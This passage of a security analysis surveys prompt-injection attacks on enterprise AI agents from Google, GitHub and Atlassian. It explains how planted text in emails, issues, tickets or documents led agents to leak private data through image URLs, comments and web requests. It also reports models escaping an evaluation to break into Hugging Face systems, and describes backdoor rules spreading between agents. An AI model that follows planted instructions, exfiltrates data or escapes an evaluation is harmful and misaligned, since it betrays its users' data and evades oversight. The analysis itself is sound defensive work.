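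Neither route involves a model, although one runs through an AI feature. ServiceNow's advisory of 19 November had listed updates that fix part of the problem, CVE-2026-125288, a way for such scripts to escape their sandbox. Varonis says templates can still read a great deal about the person who uses them. ServiceNow regards this as intended, because templates would not work without expressions that fill themselves in.

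In one respect, ServiceNow's argument is stronger here than it was for agent discovery, because a company has to give someone the role before that person can abuse it. But the company needs to know what the role allows. If Varonis is right, the role for managing Now Assist gives its holder a way to gain full administrator rights, and companies should grant it as sparingly as they grant those rights.

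## Do the same flaws appear in products from Google, GitHub, Atlassian and other vendors?

Researchers have found flaws in Google, GitHub and Atlassian products similar to those in Microsoft and Salesforce products. Between May 2025 and August 2026, they showed how to get private data out of Google's Gemini Enterprise, private GitHub repositories, and Atlassian's Jira and Confluence. Google restructured part of its product in response, while GitHub issued no fix. Atlassian fixed one flaw but left the company that reported another without an answer for more than two months.

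In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that examines the security of AI features in other vendors' software, reported a flaw in the AI assistant of Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the flaw could have allowed insider phishing. The word "insider" suggests that the attacker already had to be able to post in the company's Slack, so fewer people could have exploited this flaw than one that works through an email from anyone.

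### Google: the attacker's search ran alongside the employee's

Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, reported a flaw called GeminiJack to Google in June 2025, the same month EchoLeak became public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* says the flaw affected Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service companies use to build their own search tools.

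The attacker only had to send an employee an email or calendar invitation, or share a Google document, with instructions planted in the text. The instructions took effect only when the employee ran a search to which the text was relevant. Gemini then retrieved the text with the other results and ran both the employee's search and the attacker's, such as one for the sales department's emails. It put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the employee's browser sent them there when it requested the image.

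An attacker using EchoLeak could take only data already in Copilot's context. GeminiJack's instructions started a new search on a subject the attacker chose, so the harm depended much less on what the employee was doing.

Infosecurity Magazine says Gemini searched "authorized" data, presumably data the employee was allowed to open. The company also had to choose in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise could search. Noma points out that the system then has access to those sources for every user's queries. A company could have protected a sensitive archive by leaving it unconnected, although employees would then have had to search it some other way.

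Noma got data out more easily than Aim Labs did in EchoLeak, which required getting around both a filter and the browser's allow-list. Noma's image address pointed directly to the attacker's domain, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor SC Media mentions any control on outside images that Noma had to bypass. Leaking data through images was already a well-known technique by June 2025. Google could have restricted where images load from, even though it could not have been expected to stop every planted instruction.

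Restricting images would not have prevented everything a planted instruction can do. According to SC Media, the security company HiddenLayer found that instructions hidden in documents or emails could make Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office apps, give users phishing links.

Google confirmed Noma's report in August 2025 and had resolved the problem by November. Noma published its findings on 8 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that index and retrieve documents. It also separated the two products, so they no longer share LLM workflows.

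It is unclear how thorough Google's fix is. Noma wrote that it "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion", but Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what had changed. Google might have cleaned the retrieved text, changed how the software interprets it or rebuilt the retrieval process. Noma can reasonably say that its own attack no longer works, but it has much less basis for saying that Google fixed the underlying confusion. Separating the two products limits how far one flaw can spread, but Gemini Enterprise still has to read documents written by strangers.

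Noma described GeminiJack as "an architectural weakness" (SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*) and expects more attacks of this type. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, classified the flaw as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage it reviewed reported no actual harm (OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025)).

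### GitHub: from a public issue to a private repository

Software teams use GitHub to store code in repositories, which can be public or private. People who use a public project can report bugs or ask for changes by filing an "issue", a short post that everyone can read. In 2026 GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe an automated job, such as sorting new issues, in plain language and have an AI agent carry it out.

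Noma built a workflow of this kind to test it and published the resulting attack, GitLost, in July 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the setup. The workflow started whenever somebody assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

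Noma filed an issue that looked like a routine request but contained instructions for the agent. Once the workflow started, the agent read a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes the attacker as unauthenticated, meaning they needed no access to the target organisation. The attacker had to wait for the issue to be assigned, but that is a normal step in handling a bug report.

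The agent got its access from the workflow rather than from an employee; the customer-service agent that Zenity attacked didn't depend on an employee's access either. It could leak anything the organisation had let the workflow read, which in Noma's test was far more than the agent needed to answer a question about one public project.

The workflow leaked the data in the reply it was built to write. An allow-list of web addresses would not have helped, because the comment stayed on GitHub. In the ServiceNow ticket attack, the stolen text also stayed on the vendor's platform, but only people with access to the ticket could read it. Anyone can read a comment on a public GitHub issue, so competitors and other attackers could copy the private code too. The victim is also more likely to notice a public comment than a hidden image request.

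A year earlier, in May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner carried out a similar attack on agents that used GitHub's MCP server. An MCP server is a connector built to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Willison explains in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server let an agent read issues, open any repository its user could open, and submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. This one connector supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A malicious issue in a public repository could make the agent reveal private information about its user. That agent used a developer's access, whereas the agent in GitLost had its own access and didn't need a developer to give it a task.

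The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it when Noma published. Noma says code cannot fix it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more of the blame on how the workflow was configured.

GitHub already had a setting that could have prevented the leak. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes two limits that a team can write into a workflow. One restricts which repositories the agent can reach, such as a single repository or only public ones. The other sets a minimum trust level for the content the agent reads, so it sees only issues from trusted contributors. GitHub's software enforces both limits, whatever the model does.

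Either limit would have stopped GitLost. The trust limit would have kept the stranger's issue away from the agent, which is no use to a team that wants help with strangers' issues. The repository limit would have let the agent read the issue and reply, but left it nothing private to reveal. This is close to the rule David C endorses for LLMs that process other people's text, because an agent that can read only public repositories can read no more than the person who filed the issue. The rule is less restrictive here than on a help desk, because an agent that sorts bug reports for a public project can often do without private code, unless it has to check a report against an unreleased version.

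Noma claims more broadly, as CTech reports, that in agent-based systems the model's behaviour has replaced code in enforcing the trust boundary. This describes Noma's test workflow well, because only the model's judgement protected the private repository from the issue. It is less accurate for GitHub's product in general, since a team can restore a boundary in code by listing the repositories the agent may read. Noma is right that GitHub cannot simply patch the model's behaviour, but GitHub could still limit what a workflow that answers the public can read by default.

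### Atlassian: a support ticket handled with an employee's rights

Atlassian sells Jira, which tracks tasks and bugs, and Confluence, where teams write and share documents. Its help-desk product, Jira Service Management, lets companies open a portal where customers file support tickets. In May 2025 Atlassian launched an MCP server so AI applications could summarise tickets, draft replies and work with Jira and Confluence data.

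A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) described a demonstration by Cato Networks in which an outsider filed a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an AI model, Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions, using the engineer's permissions to collect internal data and write it into the same ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever having access to the MCP server.

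AppOmni's ticket attack on ServiceNow, published five months later, got data out the same way. But AppOmni's attacker needed an account that could file tickets, which usually means being an employee, while Cato's attacker was a member of the public using a portal designed for the public. Cato found many such portals with an ordinary web search.

The team also described a second scenario, which it did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and files a request containing hidden instructions through the partner's portal. When a product manager uses AI to answer the request, the instructions make the AI add a comment to every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. Colleagues would expect a link there to be safe. An engineer later clicks it and infects their computer with malware.

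Willison (2025) presented Cato's finding alongside Atlassian's own description of the server's security and called it the classic lethal trifecta. Responsibility is harder to assign here than for Copilot, because Atlassian supplied the connector, another company supplied the model, and the customer put them together. Cato attributes the risk to a pattern that many companies are likely to adopt rather than to a specific vendor. But Atlassian knew that its help desk took tickets from the public, and it offered a connector that could read those tickets and write to them.

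Neither Cato's post nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* includes a reply from Atlassian. Cato advises companies to block MCP actions that create, add or edit content, or to raise an alert when an agent uses them, and it sells a product that can do this. Blocking these actions would have kept the stolen data out of the ticket, but it would also stop agents from posting replies, one of the uses Atlassian built the server for. An alert would let agents keep replying, but someone would have to check it before the customer read the ticket.

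### Rovo: one flaw repaired, another left open

Atlassian also has an assistant, Rovo, which searches a company's Atlassian products and other connected systems, answers questions and runs agents. Two security companies found separate ways to steal data through Rovo in 2026 and published them in the same week of August.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that started the same way as Varonis' SearchLeak, with a link. When an employee clicked it, the link put the attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat. Rovo gave no warning and did not ask for confirmation. The attacker did not need to know which organisation the employee belonged to, because Atlassian filled in the employee's default organisation if the link left that part blank.

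Rovo then worked with the employee's permissions, which could be broad. Varonis counts more than 50 platforms that companies can connect, including Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Varonis pointed to ResearchAgent, a part of Rovo that browses the web by itself over several steps, as a way to send data out. In the test submitted to Atlassian, Rovo took a private API key, a code that gives one program access to another, from a Confluence page. It put the key into the address of an image on the attacker's server and fetched the image (The Hacker News (2026)). An attacker with such a key might be able to enter a system that Rovo could not reach.

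Atlassian handled that report much as Microsoft and Salesforce had handled others. It paid $6,000 through Bugcrowd, a service that runs bounty programmes, and deployed a server-side fix on 8 July 2026, which the reporter confirmed. The flaw received no CVE.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that starts when an employee uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, then adds the contents to the attacker's web address and opens it. The attacker reads the data in the server's log. If the employee returns to the chat later, it shows only Rovo's suggested changes to the tickets.

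PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News hesitates to use that label because the employee has to give Rovo the poisoned file. The label is defensible because uploading a document is normal use of an assistant, but the attack still depends on the employee obtaining that particular file. PromptArmor says a support ticket or a connected outside system could also deliver the instructions. A ticket would require even less from the employee, but PromptArmor demonstrated only the uploaded file.

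The attack also worked when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. According to PromptArmor, that setting stops Rovo from searching the web but does not remove the tool that opens web pages. The tool also did not check whether Rovo had composed the address itself, which was the relevant check. Atlassian's documentation for the setting does not specify whether it covers such requests, so an administrator could easily have believed that turning off web search stopped Rovo from contacting outside sites. Microsoft's customers faced a similar problem when they relied on the documentation for Copilot's sandbox. However, the evidence for Rovo is weaker, because The Hacker News had found no independent reproduction of PromptArmor's result.

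PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the company and gave it a case number two days later, then did not respond to follow-ups on 4 June and 29 July. PromptArmor published on 5 August and said that Rovo was still vulnerable. Atlassian had fixed the link flaw four weeks earlier, but that fix may not have helped because PromptArmor's attack used no link. In both attacks, Rovo sent the data out by requesting a URL that the attacker's instructions had told it to build. PromptArmor says Rovo also displays images from its answers, which could give attackers a second way to extract data, but it did not demonstrate a full attack using images. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm whether Atlassian had fixed the flaw PromptArmor reported.

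Customers have only partial control over this risk. Rovo is on by default for Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and Varonis says organisations cannot fully uninstall it. Administrators can block its features for individual apps, but Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as any Jira app on the site still has Rovo enabled.

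## Which kinds of flaw recur across vendors?

Three kinds of flaw recur in nearly every vendor's products covered so far: a model follows text that a stranger planted, an agent fetches more data than its work requires, and that data can leave the company. Links that fill in a prompt, failed access checks and unsafe defaults are less common and affect fewer vendors.

These findings come from 20 cases in products that companies use to run agents. Seven concern Microsoft, four ServiceNow, three Salesforce, three Atlassian, two GitHub (which Microsoft owns) and one Google. A case can belong to several classes, and each class has a one-sentence test:

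- Planted text: did the model follow instructions that an attacker had put in content the agent was reading?
- Excess reading: did the agent fetch records that no legitimate request called for?
- Way out: did the agent's output or actions carry data to a place outside the company that the attacker could read?
- Prompt link: did a link put the attacker's words where the user's own question goes?
- Access check: did software fail to check who was making a request, or whether that person was allowed to make it?
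- Unsafe default: did the attack rely on a weaker choice that the vendor had made for every customer, when a safer one was available?

| Case | Planted text | Excess reading | Way out | Prompt link | Access check | Unsafe default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | yes | | image, through Teams | | | |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | | yes | image, through Bing | yes | | |
| ChatMate (Microsoft) | yes | yes | sandbox host's network | | yes | |
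| ReLeak (Microsoft) | yes | | image through Bing, saved files, sandbox | | | |
| Zenity's customer-service agent (Microsoft) | yes | yes | email | | | |
| Tenable's travel agent (Microsoft) | | yes | chat reply | | yes | |
| ShareLeak (Microsoft) | yes | yes | email | | | |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | yes | yes | image, through an expired domain | | | |
| SalesBleed (Salesforce) | yes | yes | DNS look-up | | | |
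| PipeLeak (Salesforce) | yes | yes | email | | | yes |
| BodySnatcher (ServiceNow) | | | | | yes | yes |
| Second-order injection (ServiceNow) | yes | yes | | | | yes |
| Critical flaws of August 2026 (ServiceNow) | | | | | yes | |
| Session takeover (ServiceNow) | | | | | yes | |
| GeminiJack (Google) | yes | yes | image | | | |
| GitLost (GitHub) | yes | yes | public comment | | | |
| GitHub MCP attack (GitHub) | yes | yes | pull request | | | |
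| Support-ticket attack (Atlassian) | yes | yes | support ticket | | | |
| RovoBlast (Atlassian) | | yes | image | yes | | |
| Rovo document attack (Atlassian) | yes | | web request | | | |
| Total of 20 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

An empty cell means that the public accounts don't show the flaw. It doesn't mean that the product was free of it.

Some table cells required judgement. EchoLeak and the Rovo document attack took only what the assistant had already gathered for the employee, so neither counts as excess reading. The accounts of ReLeak don't make clear whether it did the same. Tenable's attacker typed requests as an ordinary customer, so nobody had planted anything. PipeLeak counts as an unsafe default because Salesforce later made human confirmation standard for email. ReLeak doesn't, because Microsoft's rule against external email had only just reached preview when Cato reported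 its findings.

The totals also depend on how flaws are grouped. ReLeak's three routes share one row and ServiceNow's three critical flaws of August 2026 share another, though one of these, an SQL injection, fits the access class only loosely. The table leaves out attacks on the consumer version of Copilot and cases whose public accounts are too brief to classify, such as the 2024 flaw in Slack's assistant.

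The table shows that planted text and excess reading have each turned up in the products of all six vendors, and a way out in the products of every vendor except ServiceNow. It can't show that 70% of the flaws in agent platforms involve planted text, because the sample is not random. Researchers chose which products to attack and published what worked, and most of them work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Teams at Noma, Varonis and Cato found nine of the 20 cases, if Aim Labs counts as part of Cato.

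Reports of prompt-link flaws depend heavily on who is looking for them. Varonis found both cases in the table and two more in the consumer Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes the three Copilot attacks as a single pattern, in which one click on a legitimate-looking link is enough. The lack of a similar report on Google or Salesforce may only mean that nobody has tried the attack there.

### New flaws, and old ones with a new trigger

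In 16 of the 20 cases, a model followed instructions that its user had not written. These instructions were in content the agent read in 14 cases and came through a link in the other two.

Planted text resembles stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone leaves a script on a web page and it runs in the browser of whoever opens the page next. ServiceNow's second-order injection and the template route in its session takeover are nearly the same attack, except that only the first relies on a model. Planted text is still the one class of flaw that language models made new. Software can block a script, but that standard repair, like the one for SQL injection, does not carry over to text that a model reads.

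Prompt links are harder to place, but they are better described as a new way to trigger an old web flaw, cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in person's browser send a command the person never intended. Web developers prevent this by checking that the command came from the site's own page. An assistant that waited for the user to press a key before acting on a pre-filled question would be applying much the same idea. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Varonis regards the link as the AI-specific part of SearchLeak, but that is true only of what the words do once they reach the assistant.

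Language models don't cause failed access checks. Two of the five cases involve no model, and the travel agent didn't check who owned a booking, a mistake ordinary websites have made for decades. Unsafe defaults are an equally old problem, although a setting that lets agents recruit each other is new.

Agents that can read more data than they need violate the principle of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access that the job requires. Companies violated this principle long before they had agents, but now text written by an outsider can make an agent use its excess access.

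In nine of the 16 cases where a model followed someone else's instructions, the data could leave only because a conventional security control was also missing or incomplete. In one case, a Microsoft server fetched any address it received, and in another, a domain on an allow-list had expired. Engineers knew about such faults long before agents existed, but now a model writes the address. In other cases, the data left by a route that was not a flaw.

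In the other seven, the data reached the attacker through a function that worked as intended. Zenity's agent, ShareLeak and PipeLeak sent it by email, the GitHub attacks put it in a comment and a pull request, and the ServiceNow and Atlassian attacks put it in a ticket.

### Where the OWASP list differs

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. In December 2025 it published a similar list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers contributed, and the review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

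The ten risks are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents.

The list's categories cover many of the flaws in the table. Goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do, covers both planted text and prompt links. BodySnatcher fits identity and privilege abuse, and the sandbox attacks on Copilot fit unexpected code execution. The second-order injection at ServiceNow, which passed from one agent to another, falls under communication between agents.

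The largest difference is that none of OWASP's ten names refers to the most common class in the table, the route by which data leaves a company (the "way out"). GeminiJack would count as a goal hijack, a name that would not prompt a security team to check which sites the assistant's answers can load images from. OWASP also has no separate heading for unsafe defaults. It mostly sorts flaws by what happens to the agent, while the six classes sort them by what failed around it, which is more useful to someone deciding what to fix.

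OWASP's list describes agents that change things better than the excess-reading test does, because the test doesn't cover writing. The test leaves out the travel agent that cut a price to zero and the ServiceNow agent that created an administrator, and both fit OWASP's tool misuse category.

The list also includes supply chain flaws, cascading failures and rogue agents, which none of the 20 cases illustrates. Memory poisoning appears only in the consumer Copilot, where CoSnitch used it, according to TechRadar. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says the list is "built from real incidents, not theory", which may still be right, because incidents have happened in other kinds of product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding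 extension in July 2025, though a syntax error kept it from running. The paper also cites a study of 98,380 publicly available agent skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do), which confirmed that 157 were malicious.

The examples closest to rogue agents in Matsuoka's paper come from AI developers' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no person directing the individual steps. Matsuoka warns against treating this as a spontaneous rebellion, since the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them.

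The OWASP list is not fully independent of the case reports. Keren Katz, who co-leads it, manages AI security at Tenable, which built the travel agent, and Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury endorsed the list at its launch. The list and the reports agree partly because the same people looked at the same attacks.

In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) classify vulnerabilities using academic research instead. They screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and sorted 13 types of vulnerability into four layers: what the agent perceives, how it reasons, how it acts and how it interacts with others. Only 3.5% of the papers, which would be three, dealt with the security of code execution. Researchers broke out of Copilot's sandbox restrictions twice the following year. Hossain and colleagues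 attribute agents' insecurity to weak isolation between the layers, which lets a fault in one spread to the next.

### Testing planted text across 24 business products

The case reports show that an attack worked at least once, but they seldom show how often it would work. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) measured how often attacks using planted text succeed. They work for StackOne Technologies, the source of the protective filter that the paper tests.

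In one study, researchers connected a model to mock versions of 24 business products, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Jira and SharePoint. In each of 215 scenarios, a well-meaning user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the week's meetings. The attacker controls only some of the content the agent will read, such as a calendar entry or a customer note. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the attacker's content anew for each run and gets up to five attempts, with feedback on why the last one failed. Haiku also judges whether the attack succeeded.

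The attacks exploit details the user left unspecified rather than giving the agent blunt commands, much as the EchoLeak email posed as a routine business request. The three main types get the agent to repeat the attacker's link in its answer, send a permitted message to the wrong recipient, or include the attacker's text in a message to the right recipient.

Without any protective filter, the attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the eight models, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Success rates against OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models were between 64% and 73%. These figures include attacks that only partly succeeded.

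They are also too high as estimates of everyday risk. From a pool of 1,731 scenarios, Dingeto and Leeney kept only those in which the attack had at least partly succeeded against Haiku during development. They acknowledge that the absolute rates are therefore an upper bound and rely on the ranking of the models instead. But the selection also affects the ranking, at least for Haiku, whose 79.5% comes from scenarios chosen because they had worked against it. The 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet is therefore weaker evidence about the two models' training than the paper suggests. Using Haiku as the judge seems to have mattered less. When GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the same attempts, the two models agreed in 92% of cases on whether harm had occurred, and most of the disagreements were cases in which Haiku had found no harm.

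Two other types of attack almost never worked on any model. In these, the planted text asked the agent to change an extra field or use an extra tool that the user had explicitly ruled out, for example by telling the agent to update only the description. These limits held even when the model was otherwise easy to mislead. But few employees include such limits in their requests, and an agent that starts work when an email arrives has no user to set them.

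Another 50 scenarios tested attacks that crossed from one product to another, with the planted text in the first and the harmful action in the second. The attacks succeeded against Haiku in 34 of them (68%), but with so few scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The other seven models were not tested this way. An appendix gives the number of scenarios as 49 and describes the experiments as planned for a later version, so part of the paper seems to be out of date.

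The paper's results for injection filters fit the Copilot cases. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught none of 133 planted texts, and the best of the four existing open-source filters caught 13 while wrongly flagging 15 of 110 harmless ones. Dingeto and Leeney attribute this to the filters being trained on chat, which looks different from the text in a customer record. Their own filter, trained on planted text of this kind, caught 132 and flagged none of the harmless ones. In live runs, it cut the attack success rate on three models from about 87% to about 11%.

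However, they re-ran the same attack texts with the filter switched on, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to it. Matsuoka cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although near-zero attack success had originally been reported for many of them.

### When every part is harmless by itself

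The seven cases in which every function worked as intended fit what security researchers call a compositional attack. *AGATE* (2026) defines this as an attack that spreads a harmful effect over several operations, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. Each operation can be legitimate on its own, and the harm depends on the operations' order and details and on who authorised them.

Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, tries to set out which parts have to come together. His paper, dated 8 August 2026, gives five conditions for a leak:

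S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

Data leaks only when an agent has access to a secret, something triggers the malicious behaviour, the agent has the authority to act, there is a permitted route out, and an attacker can receive the result. The secret, the trigger and the route out correspond closely to Willison's lethal trifecta. Matsuoka uses EchoLeak as an example and points out that receiving email, retrieving documents the user may read, contacting a web address and returning an answer can each look legitimate in isolation.

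Most of the paper concerns a worse scenario, which he names "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its leaders. Many agents carry the same dormant rule, a later message activates it, and they all start deleting data. Six conditions are always necessary: a rule is in place, it survives until someone needs it, something triggers it, the agent has the authority to act, it can reach valuable data, and recovery fails. The attack also has to reach many agents, and Matsuoka describes three ways for that to happen:

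- The rule arrives inside a widely used model or add-on, and a broadcast message triggers it.
- An attacker writes the rule into agents' memory after release, and a broadcast message triggers it.
- Infected agents pass it on to one another.

From this he derives the smallest sets of conditions a defender must remove to block every path. Removing any one of the six common conditions is enough, because all three paths need them. A defender who can't remove any of those can block broadcast messages, which stops the first two paths, and keep agents from infecting each other, which stops the third. The remaining option is to block tampered releases, tampered memory and infection between agents together. A company that only scans models before installing them, or only filters incoming messages, therefore leaves at least one path open.

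Groups of agents that look safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose each infected agent in a well-connected group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group, while each infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. Within either group alone, the infection dies out because each case causes fewer than one new case. But the groups also reinfect each other, and the combined growth factor (the largest eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 table of these rates) is 1.092 per generation, so the infection spreads. In general, when both within-group rates are below one, the infection sustains itself if the product of the two cross-group rates exceeds the product of the amounts by which the within-group rates fall short of one. Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. With tighter isolation,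 the growth factor falls to 0.381 and the infection dies out.

Matsuoka says he invented these numbers for illustration. He ran no experiments, and his conclusions about what blocks an attack assume that the controls sit outside the model and cover every route, an assumption the Copilot filters did not meet. He found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that followed the whole Order 66 path. He also cautions that proving each step is possible does not prove that the steps have ever happened together, or that each would be as likely in combination as it was alone. By that standard, the seven cases are better evidence for compositional risk than his scenario, because in each of them researchers completed the attack from planted text to disclosed data, though in test set-ups.

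## What have vendors changed, and what do they leave to the customer?

Vendors have added defences at every stage of these attacks, from when an agent reads a stranger's text to when data leaves. Users hardly notice the probabilistic defences, such as filters, but attackers who study them usually get through. Deterministic defences are much harder to bypass, but they stop agents from doing some legitimate work, and vendors often leave customers to switch them on.

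### Filters and better-trained models

Companies that build their own agents can also use Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection classifier, but it only detects attacks. Microsoft says the application then has to block the prompt or take other defensive action. The lack of such a response may explain why the ShareLeak agent sent its email after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the request.

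Google DeepMind published detailed tests of defences like this one in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team planted instructions in emails and calendar events and measured how often Gemini 2.0 Flash obeyed them by sending out private data, such as an invented passport number. With no defences, at least one of the team's three automated attack methods worked in over 70% of test cases in every set-up. Writing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

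They then added eight defences, one at a time, and first tested each against attacks written for the undefended model. The filters did only moderately well. One flagged text that looked statistically unnatural. It was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, which would mean a lot of lost mail at a large company, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Another filter used a second model to judge whether the agent's response made sense given the user's request, without showing it the retrieved text. Capsule's product judges actions in a similar way.

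When Shi and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, the attacks did at least as well as the untuned versions in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. They suspect that the other eight results reflect problems with the tuning and are weak evidence of the defences' strength.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, paired with the responses the model should have given. Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average across six comparisons with Gemini 2.0, with no noticeable loss of general ability. But the strongest attack method still worked in 53.6% of the email cases, down from 99.8%, and in 94.6% of the calendar cases, down from 100%. Google had kept the calendar tool out of the training, so the training may do little to stop a determined attacker from misusing tools left out of it. The tests covered the model alone, and Google's products add other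 safeguards.

Detectors that examine the model's internal state instead of the text, such as Microsoft's TaskTracker, have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites attacks that evade such detectors. Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked prompt injection defences, and released their prompts, more than 370,000 in all. These should ease the shortage of realistic injections that Ravia described after EchoLeak, but a filter trained on them would still have to recognise injections disguised in new ways.

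### Marking text as data

Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text to help the model decide whether to follow instructions in it, but the decision is still the model's. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested its three forms on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. Without Spotlighting, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed at least half the time. Putting delimiters around the document roughly halved that rate. Inserting a special character between the words cut it to about 3% when the model was summarising and 8% when it was answering questions. Encoding the document, which the model then had to decode as it read, cut the rates to 0% and 1.8% respectively.

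Adding the special character did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, while GPT-4 still mostly performed well, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

A request for one keyword is an easy attack to resist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Matsuoka cites, tested Spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It found that the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an attack that searched for better wordings succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers also found 265 attacks that worked.

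The version of Spotlighting it describes uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against because an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. But Shi and colleagues tested the version that inserts characters throughout the text and found it only marginally effective. A warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information worked better. In a real product, such a warning could also keep an assistant from sharing information that its user wants to share.

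Spotlighting is still worth using because it adds almost no overhead and stops careless attackers, but a company should not rely on it to protect a customer database.

### Closing routes and narrowing access

Microsoft advises organisations to design their systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, for instance by closing exfiltration channels. Later attacks suggest that when vendors close one route, researchers find another. After Salesforce restricted web addresses with Trusted URLs Enforcement, for example, the PipeLeak attack sent data out by email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a planted instruction can still make a sandboxed agent send data in a plausible-looking message if the company permits outgoing email.

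Limiting what an agent can read protects data even when the agent still has ways to send data out. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a company can attach sensitivity labels to confidential files and use Purview to stop Copilot from summarising them. The company has to label the files first, and its employees then can't use Copilot to summarise them for legitimate work either. The rule also depends on Copilot applying the labels correctly, which a bug prevented for some customers in early 2026.

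Vendors have been slower to narrow what agents may do by default. Microsoft leaves its rule against external email off by default, ServiceNow kept the settings that let agents recruit each other, and Atlassian ships Rovo switched on. A safer default protects companies that never read the documentation, but it can break agents that customers already use, which probably explains some of the vendors' reluctance.

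### Rules based on where data came from

Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow instructions planted in the text it reads. Both record where each piece of data came from, and ordinary software checks each action against that record.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result.

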